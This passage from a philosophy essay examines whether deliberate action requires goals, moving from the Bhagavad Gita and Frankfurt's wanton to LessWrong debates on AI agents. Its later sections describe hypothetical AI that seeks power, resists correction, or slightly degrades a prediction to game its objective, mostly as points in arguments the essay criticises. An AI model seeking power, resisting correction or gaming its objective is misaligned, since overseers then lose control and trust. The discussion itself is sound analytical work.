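Many modern interpreters avoid the contradiction by reading the advice loosely. They say that Krishna forbids only certain desires, such as selfish ones or desires for the results of an action, and that Arjuna may still desire to do his duty. Christopher Framarin, in *Desire and Motivation in Indian Philosophy* (2009), argues that we should take the advice literally, as telling us to act without any desire. He thinks other interpreters assume too readily that action requires desire. In earlier work, he distinguished desires from goals and argued that intentional action requires a goal but not a desire.

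If he is right, Arjuna can aim an arrow at an enemy, allow for the wind and shoot again if he misses, all without longing to win. Smith would say that whatever makes Arjuna correct his aim is a desire, because it disposes him to bring something about. In that broad sense, action without desire is probably a contradiction. But "desire" may also mean a state that leaves a person pleased when he succeeds and disappointed when he fails. Arjuna could lack this and still fight, just as a surgeon may operate with great care without feeling excited.

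The minimal claim does not depend on which sense we choose, because Arjuna has a goal in either sense. In the poem, even people who act without attachment have purposes. Krishna says that there is nothing in the universe he needs to gain, but he keeps acting because the worlds would fall into ruin if he stopped. He adds that wise people should act to hold the world together. The Sanskrit describes such a person as *cikīrṣu*, "wishing to do". An opponent of the literal reading could cite this word as evidence of a desire, though Framarin could reply that it expresses only a purpose.

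### Preparing for a goal the agent might have

An agent can also have goals that it doesn't know about, as the woman does if she takes the early bus to avoid a man without admitting it to herself. Lučiūnas, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, argued from this kind of ignorance that all intelligent agents will end up seeking power. He was objecting to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal.

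In *Alignment is not intelligent*, a conversation with the chatbot Claude, he starts with an intelligence that has no goal. We might expect it to conclude that all outcomes are equally good. Lučiūnas thinks that it will notice instead that it may have a preference later, and will therefore prepare for as many possible preferences as it can. *Orthogonality Thesis burden of proof* sets out a version of the argument in four steps:

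1. There is an intelligent agent.
2. It learns from Gödel's incompleteness theorems and similar results that it doesn't know what it doesn't know.
3. It concludes that there may be something it cares about without knowing it.
4. It searches endlessly for this thing, which amounts to seeking power.

Lučiūnas adds that any goal the agent started with becomes irrelevant, because intelligence overrides instinct.

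Gödel's theorems show that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given formal system. That isn't evidence that an agent has a hidden goal. But the argument could work without the theorems, since few agents can be certain that they know all their own goals or what they will want next year.

Commenters raised the more serious objection that the agent will prepare for a future goal only if it already cares whether it achieves that goal, and caring about this is itself a goal. One of them asked why the agent shouldn't be indifferent to its future goals, or even try to frustrate them. Lučiūnas had compared the agent to people who get health checks because they don't know whether they are ill. But those people want to be well, and the woman who favours nothing would have no reason to see a doctor.

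Nagel's work suggests a better version of the argument. He held that if someone will have a reason to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks, she has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not she now wants to be ready. If so, an agent might begin to prepare without already caring about its future, and the commenters would be wrong to say that the caring must come first. But once the agent takes lessons in order to be ready, being ready is one of its goals. It has acquired a goal by reasoning, so it is no longer an agent that seeks power without having goals.

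Nagel's traveller also knows what she will have reason to do, whereas Lučiūnas's agent has only failed to rule out various goals, some of which conflict. It may come to want as much metal as possible or an untouched landscape. Suppose that taking over a mine now would be worth 10 to it in the first case and −10 in the second. If *p* is the probability that it will want metal, the expected value of taking over the mine is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. This is positive only if *p* is above ½, and the agent can't infer that from not knowing what it will want.

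Lučiūnas could answer that some kinds of power, such as money in the bank, help with many goals and interfere with few. This is often true of people. A student who doesn't know what career she wants is wise to save money and pass her exams. But commenters also mentioned possible goals such as minimizing resource use or not preparing for anything.

Lučiūnas also argued that an agent can't rule out an outcome of infinite value, and that even a tiny chance of one should outweigh everything else. This assumes that the agent wants to maximise expected value. It also leaves out the chance that the same preparations will lead to something infinitely bad.

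gerardus mercator, another participant, granted that anything intelligent can probably be construed as having a goal, but saw no logical connection between this and the goal of maximum power. That objection is correct.

### Frankfurt's wanton

A person may also seem to have no goals because she follows whichever desire is strongest. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt called an agent a wanton if it has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it to act. He thought that animals and very young children are wantons, and that some adults may be too.

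Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both want to take the drug and also want to give it up. The unwilling addict wants his desire to give up the drug to win, and feels helpless when it loses. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire wins. Frankfurt says it would be misleading to call him neutral, because this suggests that he has considered both desires and found them equally acceptable, when he has taken no position on them.

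A wanton can still deliberate, and Frankfurt allows that he may reason very well about how to get what he wants. A wanton addict may compare two dealers, choose the cheaper one, and hide some of the drug for tomorrow. He does these things for reasons, so he has goals in the thin sense. In the demanding sense that Frankfurt later gave the word, he may have no goals despite this planning, because he identifies with none of his desires.

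A wanton need not be fickle, since he might happen to want the same thing for twenty years, but he would make no effort to go on wanting it. If the woman finds she is losing interest in learning Portuguese, she may book a trip to Lisbon to revive it, whereas a wanton who lost interest would do something else.

A deliberate agent's goals must also last long enough to guide the actions they explain, although for packing an umbrella this may be only a few seconds. If the woman's wants changed completely every second, she might reach for the umbrella to keep the book dry, but she would no longer care about the book by the time her hand closed on the umbrella. She couldn't do anything that took several steps.

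### Goals taken from someone else

A taxi driver goes wherever his passengers ask. If a passenger decides halfway to the station that she would prefer the airport, he turns round without complaint, because he had no wish of his own to go to the station. But he wants to take his passengers where they ask, if only to earn the fare. That goal explains both the first route and the change of direction.

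Shah originally did not count agents like this as goal-directed. His note added to *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* excluded agents that show goal-directed behaviour only because they are looking at some other agent. A commenter asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" was not a goal, and thought the exclusion looked like a patch on the definition. Shah appears to have replied that such agents are goal-directed after all, but that pursuing another agent's goals is importantly different from pursuing one's own.

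In the discussion of *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, one participant compared a system that wants to help a person achieve her goals with one that wants to make a racing car go faster. The first has to learn what food the person likes, much as the second has to learn how the engine responds to different fuels. The participant thought the two goals were fundamentally alike, but that only the goal of helping seemed free of troublesome instrumental goals, and Shah broadly agreed. A system that cares only about the car's speed has a reason to stop anyone who tries to slow the car down, whereas a system that wants its user to get what she wants has a reason to let her correct it, provided it understands her properly.

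However, not everyone can take all their goals from others. Suppose two friends are deciding where to eat, and each wants only to go wherever the other prefers. Both have a goal in the thin sense, since each favours pleasing the other. But they can't use these goals to choose a restaurant until one of them wants something in particular to eat.

### Goal agnostic systems

Some writers hope to build AI systems that are even less attached to particular outcomes than the taxi driver. In an *FAQ* (2023), the LessWrong contributor porby proposes basing powerful AI on "goal agnostic" systems. Such a system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences it has whatever its input. There must also be only a negligible chance that randomly sampling its behaviour would turn up a dangerously capable agent that resists correction.

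A thermostat illustrates what "unconditional" means here. In the comments, porby accepted that a thermostat is goal agnostic, though not in an interesting way. But a thermostat together with a setting of 72 degrees isn't goal agnostic, because we can describe the combination as preferring that temperature. So whether a device is goal agnostic depends on whether we count its setting as part of it.

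The *FAQ* gives a more alarming example, a machine with a switch that determines whether InertBot or DevilBot is active. InertBot does nothing, while DevilBot tries to cause the worst possible outcomes. The machine has no unconditional preferences, because what it pursues depends on the switch. But it is obviously unsafe, which is why porby adds the condition about random behaviour. porby compares a large language model to a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which produces DevilBot.

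The models porby has in mind predict the next piece of text. If we give one the record of a chess game between strong players, it may continue with strong moves, and we can usefully describe the player it simulates as wanting to win. If we give it half a recipe, it continues the recipe. The same model produces both, but porby sees no reason to say that the model itself wants to win at chess.

porby argues that training encourages this separation. Suppose developers train a model to predict both ordinary chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affected its predictions in ordinary games, those predictions would be wrong, and training would weaken the preference in that setting. As developers add other games, conversations and computer programs, it becomes less and less likely that any preference about the world would improve all the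 predictions.

porby also distinguishes a good predictor from a system that wants to predict well. A system that wanted this might make one prediction slightly worse in order to make the rest of the text easier to predict. Ordinary training scores each prediction and so discourages the trick, but training that rewarded the total number of correct predictions over a long episode could encourage it. porby warned that heavy reinforcement learning with distant rewards might also give a model unpredictable goals. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively to train models for long tasks, so the argument may apply less well to current systems than to the basic predictors porby described.

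One critic asked about a person living in a simulation whose boss restarts him whenever his preferences get in the boss's way. porby replied that this person is not goal agnostic, because he still has preferences and the boss overrides them. Suppose a man values bread at −1, garlic at 1,000 and cheese at 100. He chooses garlic bread, worth 999, over cheese, even though he dislikes bread. Similarly, a system that always obeys might have preferences of its own that obedience outweighs, in which case it would not be goal agnostic.

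Another objection is that Shah's recipe for utility functions lets us describe any agent as caring only about its own outputs. porby answers that such a description is not enough, because a system is goal agnostic only if we can't describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world. But we then have to decide which descriptions to allow, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that we can't decide this from behaviour alone.

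Other critics accepted much of the proposal but doubted that it would make AI safe. One worried that a powerful system without goals might do vast and irreversible damage that no part of it wanted, because it had not worked out the consequences. porby mostly classed this as accidental misuse by people who had set the system up badly. Another critic thought it almost impossible to keep such systems away from malicious or incompetent users forever. porby agreed that misuse was an extreme concern and said that goal agnosticism does nothing by itself to prevent it.

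Even if porby is right about these systems, they are not counterexamples to the minimal claim, because porby is discussing preferences about the outside world. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page similarly says that a goal may be defined as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve, which would also leave out the honest salesman's goal.

In the thin sense, a goal can depend on a condition and can come from someone else. If a model playing chess compares two moves and chooses one because it protects the queen, protecting the queen is the model's goal, even though the model would be writing a recipe if the user had asked for one. The underlying predictor may not choose its words for a reason, in which case it doesn't act deliberately. If it does choose them for a reason, perhaps because they are the most likely continuation, it favours predicting accurately as a way of acting.
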